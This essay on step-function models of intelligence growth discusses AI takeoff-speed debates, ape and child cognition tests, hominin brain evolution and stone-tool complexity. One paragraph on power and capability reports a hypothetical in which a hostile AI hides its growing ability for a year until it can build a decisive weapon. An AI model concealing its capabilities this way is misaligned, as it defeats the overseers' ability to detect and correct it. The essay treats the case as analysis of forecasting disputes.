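# Step-function models of intelligence growth: from chimpanzees and humans to intelligence rebuilt by design

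## What does it mean for intelligence to grow in steps?

A step-function model of intelligence growth is the view that intelligence rises in jumps, with long stretches of modest gains between them. In mathematics, a step function holds one value over an interval and then moves at once to another. AI forecasters use the term more loosely, to mean a rise in capability much larger than the earlier trend would give over the same period or for the same added input. Capability here means what a system can do on stated tasks. Forecasters care about steps because of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far greater capability. If capability comes in jumps, experience with the last system before a jump may be a poor guide to the first one after it.

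The claim is that capability can jump, and that it did when the human lineage pulled away from the other apes after a very long period in which animals grew only modestly cleverer. On this view, an intelligence rebuilt by design, free of the limits that evolution put on brains, could go through several such jumps.

The If Anyone Builds It page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar argument. It argues that animal intelligence is not a single quantity, yet a clear qualitative gap separates people from chimpanzees. It adds that a gap of the same kind could open between AI and people, because biological brains have limitations that AI does not share. This argument covers only one further gap, so expecting several would need separate reasons.

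Records of past technologies and of AI performance bear on the first part of the claim. The second part rests on fossils, stone tools, brains, and experiments that compare apes with children. The third has no such record, so people argue it from the differences between brains and computers, how much room there may be above the human level, and equations for AI that does AI research. One part can also hold without the next. For example, intelligence could have jumped once in the human lineage, for reasons peculiar to apes, while machine intelligence improves along a smooth curve.

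### The shapes of growth

Short series of invented yearly scores are enough to tell the main shapes apart.

| Shape | Scores | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 10, 11, 12, 13, 40, 41, 42 | One rise of 27 where the trend gave 1 |
| Change of slope | 10, 11, 12, 13, 18, 23, 28 | The yearly gain goes from 1 to 5 and stays there |
| S-curve | 1, 2, 5, 14, 30, 43, 48, 49 | Slow start, steep middle, levelling off |
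| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | The same percentage gain every year |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60 | A percentage gain that itself keeps rising |

After the step, growth returns to the old pace of one point a year. After the change of slope, the new pace lasts, and no single year's gain is far above those that follow. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, though it can look like a jump on an ordinary graph because the last few points are so much higher than the rest. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks. Each score in the bottom row is 60 divided by the years left until year six (the first score belongs to year zero), so the formula goes to infinity in year six. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break at some point.

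S-curves are easy to mistake for steps. Someone who took only the second and sixth scores in that row would see a jump from 2 to 43. A technology's progress through several S-curves may look like a staircase if the curves are far apart, or like one steady climb if each begins before the last levels off.

### A step on what scale?

Whether a series contains a step depends on what one measures, over what span and how often. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a large step by one measure and possibly none by another. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey by a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, reports a jump in energy released per weight of explosive equal to about seven thousand years of earlier progress. It found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak.

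Time scale matters just as much. A change that takes 100,000 years is sudden to a geologist but slower than almost anything a historian studies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts about seven million years of intermediate forms between chimpanzees and humans, out of some 500 million years of evolution since the Cambrian period. If those 500 million years are scaled down to the time since the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, which launched AI as a field, the seven million become about one year. The essay admits that the comparison is forced, and there is no reason why evolution and engineering should keep the same proportions. Still, it shows how a transition with millions of years of intermediate forms can count as abrupt.

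The sampling interval also affects whether growth looks like a step. AI Impacts counted book production in Western Europe at intervals of fifty or a hundred years and found five discontinuities of more than ten years, four of which were more than a hundred years. These readings are too far apart to distinguish a leap within one decade from a steep climb across ten. The data also show a change in slope, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press.

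Even with perfect data, a smooth change in input can produce an abrupt change in output. In a threshold effect, a small change in an input causes a large change in outcome because the input passes a critical value. The textbook example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that can split further atoms. If each neutron leads, on average, to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion.

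Yudkowsky used the chain reaction as an analogy when he debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress. He grants in the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that an almost-critical pile of uranium came about an hour before the first critical one in Chicago. That precursor made little practical difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. At that constant rate, the year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

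Minds may have thresholds like this. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes mathematical results in which small differences in memory capacity lead to large differences in ability. If brains work this way, a steadily growing brain could have produced intelligence that grew in steps. The mathematics shows that this is possible, but not that it happened.

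### Inputs, capability, power and speed

Much of the argument over whether intelligence grows in steps comes from confusing four things: the inputs to an intelligence, such as neurons or computing power; its capability; its power over the world; and how fast any of these three changes.

Christiano argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky objects that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He uses both percentages figuratively, but his objection is fair. Technology has to produce cognition, and cognition has to produce impact, so smooth progress in technology need not lead to smooth growth in impact. Christiano's answer depends on what evolution was selecting for.

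Power can also lag behind capability. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, which can take a day to design but much longer to get through approval and other procedures. An AI that cut the day to an hour would be far more capable but would hardly change when anyone got vaccinated. Conversely, power could jump while capability grows smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hostile AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs to reach 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to hide its ability for a year, so outsiders would see little change before a catastrophe. The scenario is hypothetical, but it explains why the two sides can see the same lack of visible change and disagree about what is happening to the underlying capability.

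Biologists sometimes speak of steps in another sense. The Conversation's *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution* describes five transitions in how information flows through nervous systems, each of which opened new possibilities for cognition. The transitions build on one another, but the article rejects a ladder with humans at the top and notes that a bee can do things no person can. These leaps are changes in organisation. A step model of capability also needs tasks on which to compare the animals, because the leaps have no size without them.

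### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to measure the size of a jump. A researcher chooses a metric, decides what its trend was before the latest advance, and calculates how many years the advance would have taken at that rate. The size of the discontinuity is that number minus the years that actually passed.

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new device has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. A discontinuity is robust if, in a researcher's judgment, it departs clearly from a well-formed trend and is not a stray point in noisy data. By this method, the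 step in the table above, from 13 to 40, is a discontinuity of 26 years. The change of slope, from 13 to 18, is only four years, which is too small to count.

Two of the method's rules matter for the step model. First, when growth speeds up, the researchers wait for two fast points in a row before adopting the faster pace as the new trend and judging later points against it. A lasting acceleration therefore soon stops producing discontinuities. Second, a jump that only returns the metric to its earlier trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If the trend had been 200 points a century, and the metric stayed at 600 for a hundred years and then rose to 800 overnight, the discontinuity would be zero even though the rise was sudden.

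The choice of curve can also determine whether a jump counts as a discontinuity. If the 600 units are treated as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year, the 95 years become about 81. The choice matters much more for ships. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, using the usual linear or exponential curves. A hyperbolic curve through the same data leaves none above ten years. The discontinuity for the *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, drops from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

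The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the old rate, also depends on how slow that rate was. If the old trend had been 0.2 units a year, the same rise from 600 to 800, a gain of one third, would count as 995 years. So a jump of very many years doesn't necessarily mean a very large change in what people can do, and this applies to the ten events that AI Impacts classed as both large and robust.

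### Doublings of world output

Christiano proposed a different test in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*, which uses economic output to measure power over the world. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Takeoff would be slow if yearly output went 100, 110, 130, 160, 200, 400, because output doubles over the first four years, but not if it went 100, 103, 106, 109, 113, 226, because output grows only 13% before it doubles in a single year.

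The same ratio can be applied at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, so we can also apply it to the past. Daniel Kokotajlo did this for AI Impacts and found two periods when growth accelerated too quickly to count as "slow". World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, without having previously doubled in as few as 24,000 years. Estimates of output that far back are sparse, so both cases are weak evidence.

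*A slow takeoff might still look fast* and a reply to it show that this test can count takeoff as fast even when AI output grows along a smooth exponential. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and set human output at 1. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, and it takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81. With ordinary human growth included, the total has just about doubled over those four years, so a four-year doubling came first and takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and it takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. No four-year doubling came before it, so takeoff counts as fast.

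Real economies are more complicated. For instance, people and AI can raise each other's output, which would bring the gains forward and slow the takeoff. In the reply, which is evidently his own, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on worlds close to the boundary. Yudkowsky predicts that no four-year doubling will come first. He expects growth to stay near its present rate until AI kills everyone.

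### Fast against discontinuous

"Fast" describes how long a takeoff lasts, and "discontinuous" describes whether capability jumps off its earlier trend. The step in the table is discontinuous but doesn't begin a fast takeoff, since the score goes back to growing one point a year. An exponential that doubles every month is fast but continuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of growth to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on the slope is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

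In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration alone. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson also measures takeoff by how long it takes, but he tracks capability rather than output. He counts the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and about a 10% chance that it takes less than three months, but warned that these figures were not robust. Capability could rise without any sudden jumps during a three-year takeoff of this kind.

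Calling a smooth takeoff "slow" has also misled people about when it would happen. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon points out that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because AI starts speeding up AI development early. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

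## How large is the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and how suddenly did it open?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six to seven and a half million years ago. Whether human intelligence counts as a step depends on how large the gap between the two species is now and how quickly it opened. Psychologists can measure the gap by giving both species the same tests. Its timing has to be inferred from skulls and stone tools, because all the other species on the human side of the split are extinct.

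The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. A two-year-old child and a chimpanzee are about equally good at keeping track of a hidden reward, but there are tens of thousands of people for every wild chimpanzee.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and at a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days. Ten tasks, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places, dealt with the physical world, and six dealt with other individuals.

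The researchers designed the tests to distinguish two explanations of why people are clever. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should outscore apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If people instead have a special talent for learning from one another, children too young for school should outscore apes on the social tasks and score about the same on the rest.

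| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

(Theory of mind here means working out what someone else is looking at or trying to do.)

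Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, and children scored about twice as high on the social ones. But results on some of the physical tasks differed sharply. 74% of the chimpanzees used a stick to pull in a reward, compared with 23% of the children, although each participant had only one try. Children were better at locating a reward from the noise it made, at 85% against 61%. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans might therefore be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds.

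Much of the social lead also comes from the social-learning task, which had only three trials. In one, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube that held a treat. The toddlers copied her, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Without social learning, the children's social average falls to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%, so the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. That lead is still clear, but it is much smaller than the gap between 86% and 10% on social learning. The percentages are also a poor guide to how many times better one species is than another, because on many of the tasks a guess is right a third or half of the time.

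### Toddlers against grown apes

The most obvious objection is that the apes were all older than the children. As Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) point out in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, the children were two years old and the apes were between three and 21. A toddler who ties with a ten-year-old chimpanzee on the physical tasks has most of her development ahead of her, so the tie can't mean that the two species are equal. On the social tasks, an older ape may be less inclined than a toddler to copy a stranger, whatever its ability.

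Leavens and colleagues also criticize the whole line of research because the apes sat behind mesh or bars, and most had not grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them over all day, as the children had. In one earlier study, children did better on average than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, but the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children.

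Procedures sometimes differed too. One team reported that infants, but not apes, will gesture from a distance at something they want. But the team had put the infants' toys less than two metres away and the apes' food six metres away. When Leavens and others placed food at distances more like those used with the infants, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were, much as the infants had.

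The primatologist Frans de Waal told the Los Angeles Times that the toddlers had an advantage because the experimenters were of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that having a human or an ape as a partner made a difference. Tomasello and Call (2008), answering similar criticism from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, add that captive apes seem to have no fewer cognitive skills than wild ones and that apes raised by people may have more. This supports their case for studying captive animals, but it also supports Leavens, because if a human upbringing raises an ape's score, some of the measured gap comes from upbringing.

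Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) later addressed the age problem directly in *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes*, which compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged two to four. The participants were given 14 cognitive tasks, plus three more to check for differences in attention and motivation. On the physical tasks, children and apes did about equally well at two, but by four the children had moved ahead while the apes stayed at roughly the same level. On the social tasks, the children were already ahead at two and led by more at four. Wobber and colleagues conclude that the two lineages differ in the pattern and pace of development, above all in how early some social skills appear in children.

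Matching the ages therefore doesn't remove the gap. It shows that the gap widens as children grow, so no single age gives its true size. The experiment doesn't answer the objection about upbringing.

These tests may also be too coarse to distinguish well between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the 2007 tests to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. A supporter of the step model could read these results as a plateau, with monkeys, apes and ravens at one level and humans well above it. Alternatively, the tests may miss whatever separates a baboon from a chimpanzee, in which case they would be a poor way to judge how unusual the human lead is.

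### A chimpanzee with a better memory than students?

A chimpanzee seemed to beat people outright on one well-known test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa worked with three chimpanzee mothers and their three young, who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen.

In the hardest version, five numerals appeared in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and then white squares covered them. The animal had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to scan the screen, and a random sequence of touches has a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

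Ayumu, a young male, got about 79% right at 210 milliseconds, almost as good as his score at slower speeds. Nine university students got worse as the time shortened, and none came near his score at 210 milliseconds. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average. The three young chimpanzees generally did better than their mothers on an easier version of the task, but the comparison with people at these speeds depends on Ayumu alone.

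Ayumu had also practised far more than the students. He had worked with numerals since he was four, and he did ten sessions of 50 trials on the timed task, while each student did one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice and found that their accuracy matched his. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who then beat him by a wide margin, and concluded that there is no evidence that chimpanzees have a superior or different kind of spatial memory. These studies compared only four practised people with one practised chimpanzee, but that is enough to undo a claim based on comparing practised chimpanzees with unpractised people.

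The experiments still show a chimpanzee doing something difficult about as well as a person can, but that doesn't mean the two species have equal working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) reviewed a range of experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and estimated that a chimpanzee can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with seven, give or take two, for an adult human. That puts chimpanzees level with children of four or five.

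Both numbers are open to question. Read first inferred the chimpanzee figure from differences in how well the animals crack nuts. Another estimate puts the human figure at about four instead of seven, excluding the help people get from techniques such as grouping items together.

Another experiment found a larger working memory in chimpanzees. Researchers hid food in some of the small boxes in a set, and the animals had to remember which boxes they had already searched, with a 15-second break after each choice. The best performers typically remembered four items and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to BBC Science Focus' *Chimps' working memory "similar to seven-year-old children"*. Depending on the estimates used, people can hold several times as many items in working memory as chimpanzees or about the same number. Either way, the difference in memory is far smaller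 than the difference in what the two species have done.

### From two individuals to two species

People live everywhere from tropical forest to arctic tundra, as the archaeologist Charles Perreault notes in Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Chimpanzees live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa. There are more than eight billion people and, by common estimates, about 170,000 to 300,000 wild chimpanzees, or roughly 27,000 to 47,000 people for each chimpanzee. The difference in technology is hard to quantify, since chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts while people build devices such as the screens used to test Ayumu.

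The population ratio of 27,000 isn't directly comparable with the ratio of two on a social test, partly because a test score stops at 100%, while a population can keep doubling. The test also compares individual children with individual apes, whereas people in everyday life draw on what thousands of generations have worked out. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the skills that seem distinctively human. The gap between species therefore includes a stock of knowledge that no individual brain produced. The next section discusses how a modest difference between individuals could let that stock build up.

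None of these comparisons can show whether the gap opened suddenly or gradually, because they give only two points, chimpanzees and humans, and both a jump and a smooth rise would fit them. To learn what happened in between, we have to look at extinct hominins.

### Seven million years of skulls

Hominins are humans and all extinct species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Brains don't fossilise, but the inside of a skull shows how large the brain was.

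| Hominin | When it lived | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | About 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | About 3 million years ago | About 450 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | From about 2 million years ago | Very roughly 600 to 1,100 ml |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | The last few hundred thousand years | About 1,350 to 1,500 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |

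The first figure comes from a 2023 review, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and most of the others come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. A brain of 450 ml is about the size of a living great ape's.

Between seven and three million years ago, brains grew by about 100 ml, or 25 ml per million years. Over the next three million years they grew by at least 900 ml, or 300 ml per million years, twelve times as fast. In percentage terms, growth was about six times as fast. Early skulls are scarce and these figures compare only end points, but they suggest a lasting increase in the growth rate rather than a step. At the old rate, the later growth would have taken 36 million years. This would not count as an enormous discontinuity under AI Impacts' method, because the faster pace would soon become the new trend.

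The current dispute is about the last three million years. The average brain size of hominins alive at a given time can rise because brains get bigger within each species, or because small-brained species die out while big-brained ones appear. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these two causes in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*. They studied 13 species, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *The progressive evolution of human brain size* (2018), and found that a gradual increase best fits the group as a whole. Growth within lineages accounts for 64% of the trend if the fossils are divided into many species and 88% if they are divided into few. The rest comes from the appearance of larger-brained species and the extinction of smaller-brained ones.

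In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Because the hominin family tree and the exact age and species of some skulls are uncertain, they repeated the analysis on a thousand plausible trees and a thousand versions of the data. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains for their body size than earlier ones. The number of times a lineage had split into new species didn't predict its brain size, as it should have if brains grew in bursts when species formed.

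They read this as evidence against punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change in short episodes and otherwise stay much the same. They also found that growth sped up, with a shallow slope in early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, a steeper one in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and the steepest in Neanderthals.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports acceleration. It compared several models of how hominin brain size evolved relative to body size, and an accelerating trend fitted better than a steady trend or random drift.

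Other researchers see stops and starts in much the same fossils. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) pooled 14 earlier studies and sorted the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, about as precisely as they can be dated. He finds that brains grew from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from 0.7 million to about 10,000 years ago, with little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago or between the two periods of growth. If he is right, directional growth took up only a little over a third of the time studied. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also argues that the expansion was far from smooth, with frequent periods of stasis. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes a steep rise in brain size relative to body size when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago.

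The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Du and colleagues think that the smooth trends within lineages probably consist of episodes of selection separated by pauses, on a time scale too fine for the fossil record to resolve. If 285 skulls were spread evenly over three million years, there would be fewer than ten for every 100,000 years across all species alive at the time, which is too few to reveal a burst that lasted 20,000 years.

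Even the growth phases needn't have involved unusually fast evolution. Gingerich puts the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly what biologists measure in field studies of living species. A lineage could therefore have added hundreds of millilitres of brain volume, in what looks like a spurt in the fossil record, without evolving faster than living species do.

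Brain volume is an uncertain guide to capability. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain no bigger than a chimpanzee's but still made sophisticated tools. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but went extinct about 40,000 years ago. Human brains have shrunk a little since the late Stone Age, when *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 ml, yet people have since invented farming and space flight. Archaeologists look at what people made to learn what their brains could do.

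### When did stone tools get complicated?

*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the dates of known sites that the Oldowan, the oldest widespread style of flaked stone tool, began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago. The craft seems to have lasted from then on. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked the dated Oldowan sites in Africa for gaps and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge and had to reinvent it.

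A craft can be passed down for generations without improving. In cumulative culture, each generation learns from the last and adds to what it learned, which eventually produces techniques that no one could invent alone. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when stone tools first showed such techniques. They counted the steps needed to make each kind of stone tool from the last 3.3 million years. Then they worked out how complex a tool could get without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the efforts of inexperienced people, and stone flaked at random.

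| Period | Steps needed to make a tool |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | Within the baseline |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since about 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Over 2.7 million years, the most complex tools gained about one step beyond what a novice could manage, and they gained eleven more in the next 600,000 years. Of the ancient evidence, this series looks most like a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

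It is harder to say how sudden the jump was. The last row lumps together everything from 600,000 years ago onwards, so a leap at the start of the period and a slow climb throughout it would give the same range. Later periods have left far more sites, which raises the chance that one contains an unusually elaborate tool. Simple tools also persisted, since the bottom of the range hardly moved. Stone survives where wood, hide and string rot, so hominins may have done complicated things earlier that left no trace.

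Other evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then people were making stone handaxes, which are very hard to learn to make by watching, and tools with separate parts, such as stone-tipped spears. According to Arizona State University, evidence of controlled fire and hearths also becomes consistent in this period.

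Gingerich's second growth phase begins about 700,000 years ago, so brains and tools may have begun advancing rapidly at roughly the same time. Herrmann and colleagues also argued, years before the tool study, that the crucial social skills probably came after the *Homo erectus* of one to two million years ago, because its brain developed in a more chimpanzee-like pattern and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. But these dates are too imprecise to show which change came first.

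### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

For much of the twentieth century, archaeologists would have dated the great leap far later. In Europe, cave paintings, carved figurines, beads and finely worked bone appear within a short time, after about 45,000 years ago. Archaeologists call this "behavioural modernity", meaning behaviour like that of recent hunter-gatherers.

Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford, is the best-known defender of a sudden change. In *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), written with Blake Edgar, he argues that people who looked modern lived in Africa long before 50,000 years ago but behaved much like Neanderthals. Then art, ornaments, shaped bone tools and regular fishing appeared, and modern people spread across Eurasia and replaced the hominins there. Klein attributes this shift to a genetic change that reorganised the brain and perhaps made fully modern language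 possible. If he is right, humans went through a very recent step in capability.

Brains had already reached their modern size, so the change Klein proposes would leave no mark on the outside of a skull. The main evidence for it is the sudden change in behaviour it is supposed to explain.

In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks dispute that modern behaviour appeared suddenly. They argue that it looks sudden in Europe because modern people brought it with them from elsewhere, and that archaeologists mistook its arrival there for its invention. In Africa, they found the same behaviours appearing one by one at scattered sites over a very long time. On their account, blades, grindstones and pigment processing go back more than 200,000 years, while fishing, bone points and small composite tools came much later.

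Klein answered that many of the early examples were rare or badly dated, and he singled out the barbed bone points from Katanda in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. His answer has become harder to defend since excavators at Blombos Cave in South Africa found engraved pigment and shell beads from about 75,000 years ago.

In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will agree with McBrearty and Brooks that modern behaviour did not appear as a package at a single threshold. But they also reject the idea that it built up steadily across Africa. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, lasted for a while and sometimes vanished, and there were long periods with little change. Scerri and Will think that people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that population size and contact between populations determined how much of that ability is visible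 in the archaeological record.

I think this is the strongest argument against Klein, because a skill that comes and goes is hard to explain by a lasting genetic change.

Even a change described as "gradual" in this dispute can be fast on an evolutionary timescale. Perhaps 200,000 years, or about 8,000 human generations, passed between the first pigments and 50,000 years ago, so no one alive at the time would have noticed the change. But that is only about 3% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. On a plot of the whole seven million years, the slow assembly McBrearty and Brooks describe could appear as a nearly vertical line.

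### The sapient paradox

If people had modern brains by 50,000 years ago, and quite possibly long before, then farming, cities and writing came remarkably late. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew named this delay the "sapient paradox". He reasoned that babies everywhere now have much the same abilities, so the genetic basis of those abilities must have been in place by about 60,000 years ago, when the ancestors of today's Eurasians, Australians and Americans were leaving Africa. Yet settled villages and farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and cities and writing a little over 5,000 years ago. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, so by that count 96% of our species' existence had passed before anyone farmed.

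Most of the enormous gap in numbers between people and chimpanzees opened in the last 12,000 years, with no growth in the brain to explain it. Rough estimates put the world's human population at the start of farming at about four million. That is only 13 to 24 times the number of wild chimpanzees alive today, and chimpanzees were probably more numerous then. The human population has since grown by a factor of 2,000, or eleven doublings. The latest doubling, from four to eight billion, took 48 years.

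Renfrew argues that settled life let people build up property, ritual and new kinds of value around material things, and that these made larger societies possible. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger offered a simpler explanation in 2001. They argue that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and unstable for farming, and that carbon dioxide was too scarce for crops to grow well. This would explain why several distant peoples took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the ice age ending, which is hard to explain by culture alone. But climate can't be the full explanation, because some regions with good conditions took thousands of years longer than others to start farming.

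On either account, humans were highly capable for tens of thousands of years before they became powerful. An observer who judged early *Homo sapiens* by population or buildings would have seen just another large mammal, and would later have dated the rise of human intelligence to the invention of farming. The section on whether the human case predicts a jump in AI covers what forecasters can fairly infer from this delay.

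The table sets out the shape of each record at the scale on which researchers can see it.

| Measure | Time scale | Step or climb? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reasoning in children and apes | Childhood | About level at two, with children ahead by four; no record of how the gap evolved |
| Social learning in children and apes | Childhood | A wide gap already at two; no living species in between to show its history |
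| Brain volume | Seven million years | A climb, with a change of slope around three to two million years ago |
| Brain volume | Intervals of 100,000 years | Disputed: two spurts for Gingerich, an accelerating climb within species for Püschel and colleagues |
| Complexity of stone tools | 3.3 million years | Close to a step, at about 600,000 years ago |
| Complexity of stone tools | Within the last 600,000 years | Unknown, since the study's last period covers all of it |
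| Art, ornaments and complex toolkits | The last 300,000 years | A step at 50,000 years ago for Klein; a slow assembly for McBrearty and Brooks; a patchwork for Scerri and Will |
| Population and social complexity | 300,000 years | A step, at about 12,000 years ago |
| Population and social complexity | Centuries | A climb that sped up |

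## How could a modest change in the brain have so large an effect?

A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and consists of much the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement. That difference looks small compared with the difference in population, with tens of thousands of people alive for every wild chimpanzee. Some researchers think that extra neurons were enough to produce such a large effect. Others think that people gained one new ability, that they began to copy one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate, or that larger brains and growing culture reinforced each other. Not all of these accounts require a jump in intelligence itself, which may have risen gradually while people's knowledge grew suddenly.

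### More of the same

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons, and counting them in small samples. The average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that matters most for planning, language and other complex thought. The cortical count is uncertain. Three research groups got averages between 10 and 21 billion, and individual counts within each study varied by 100% or more.

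| Species | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Human | About 16 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | About 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 8 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Macaques and baboons | 1 to 3 billion |
| Giraffe | 1.7 billion |

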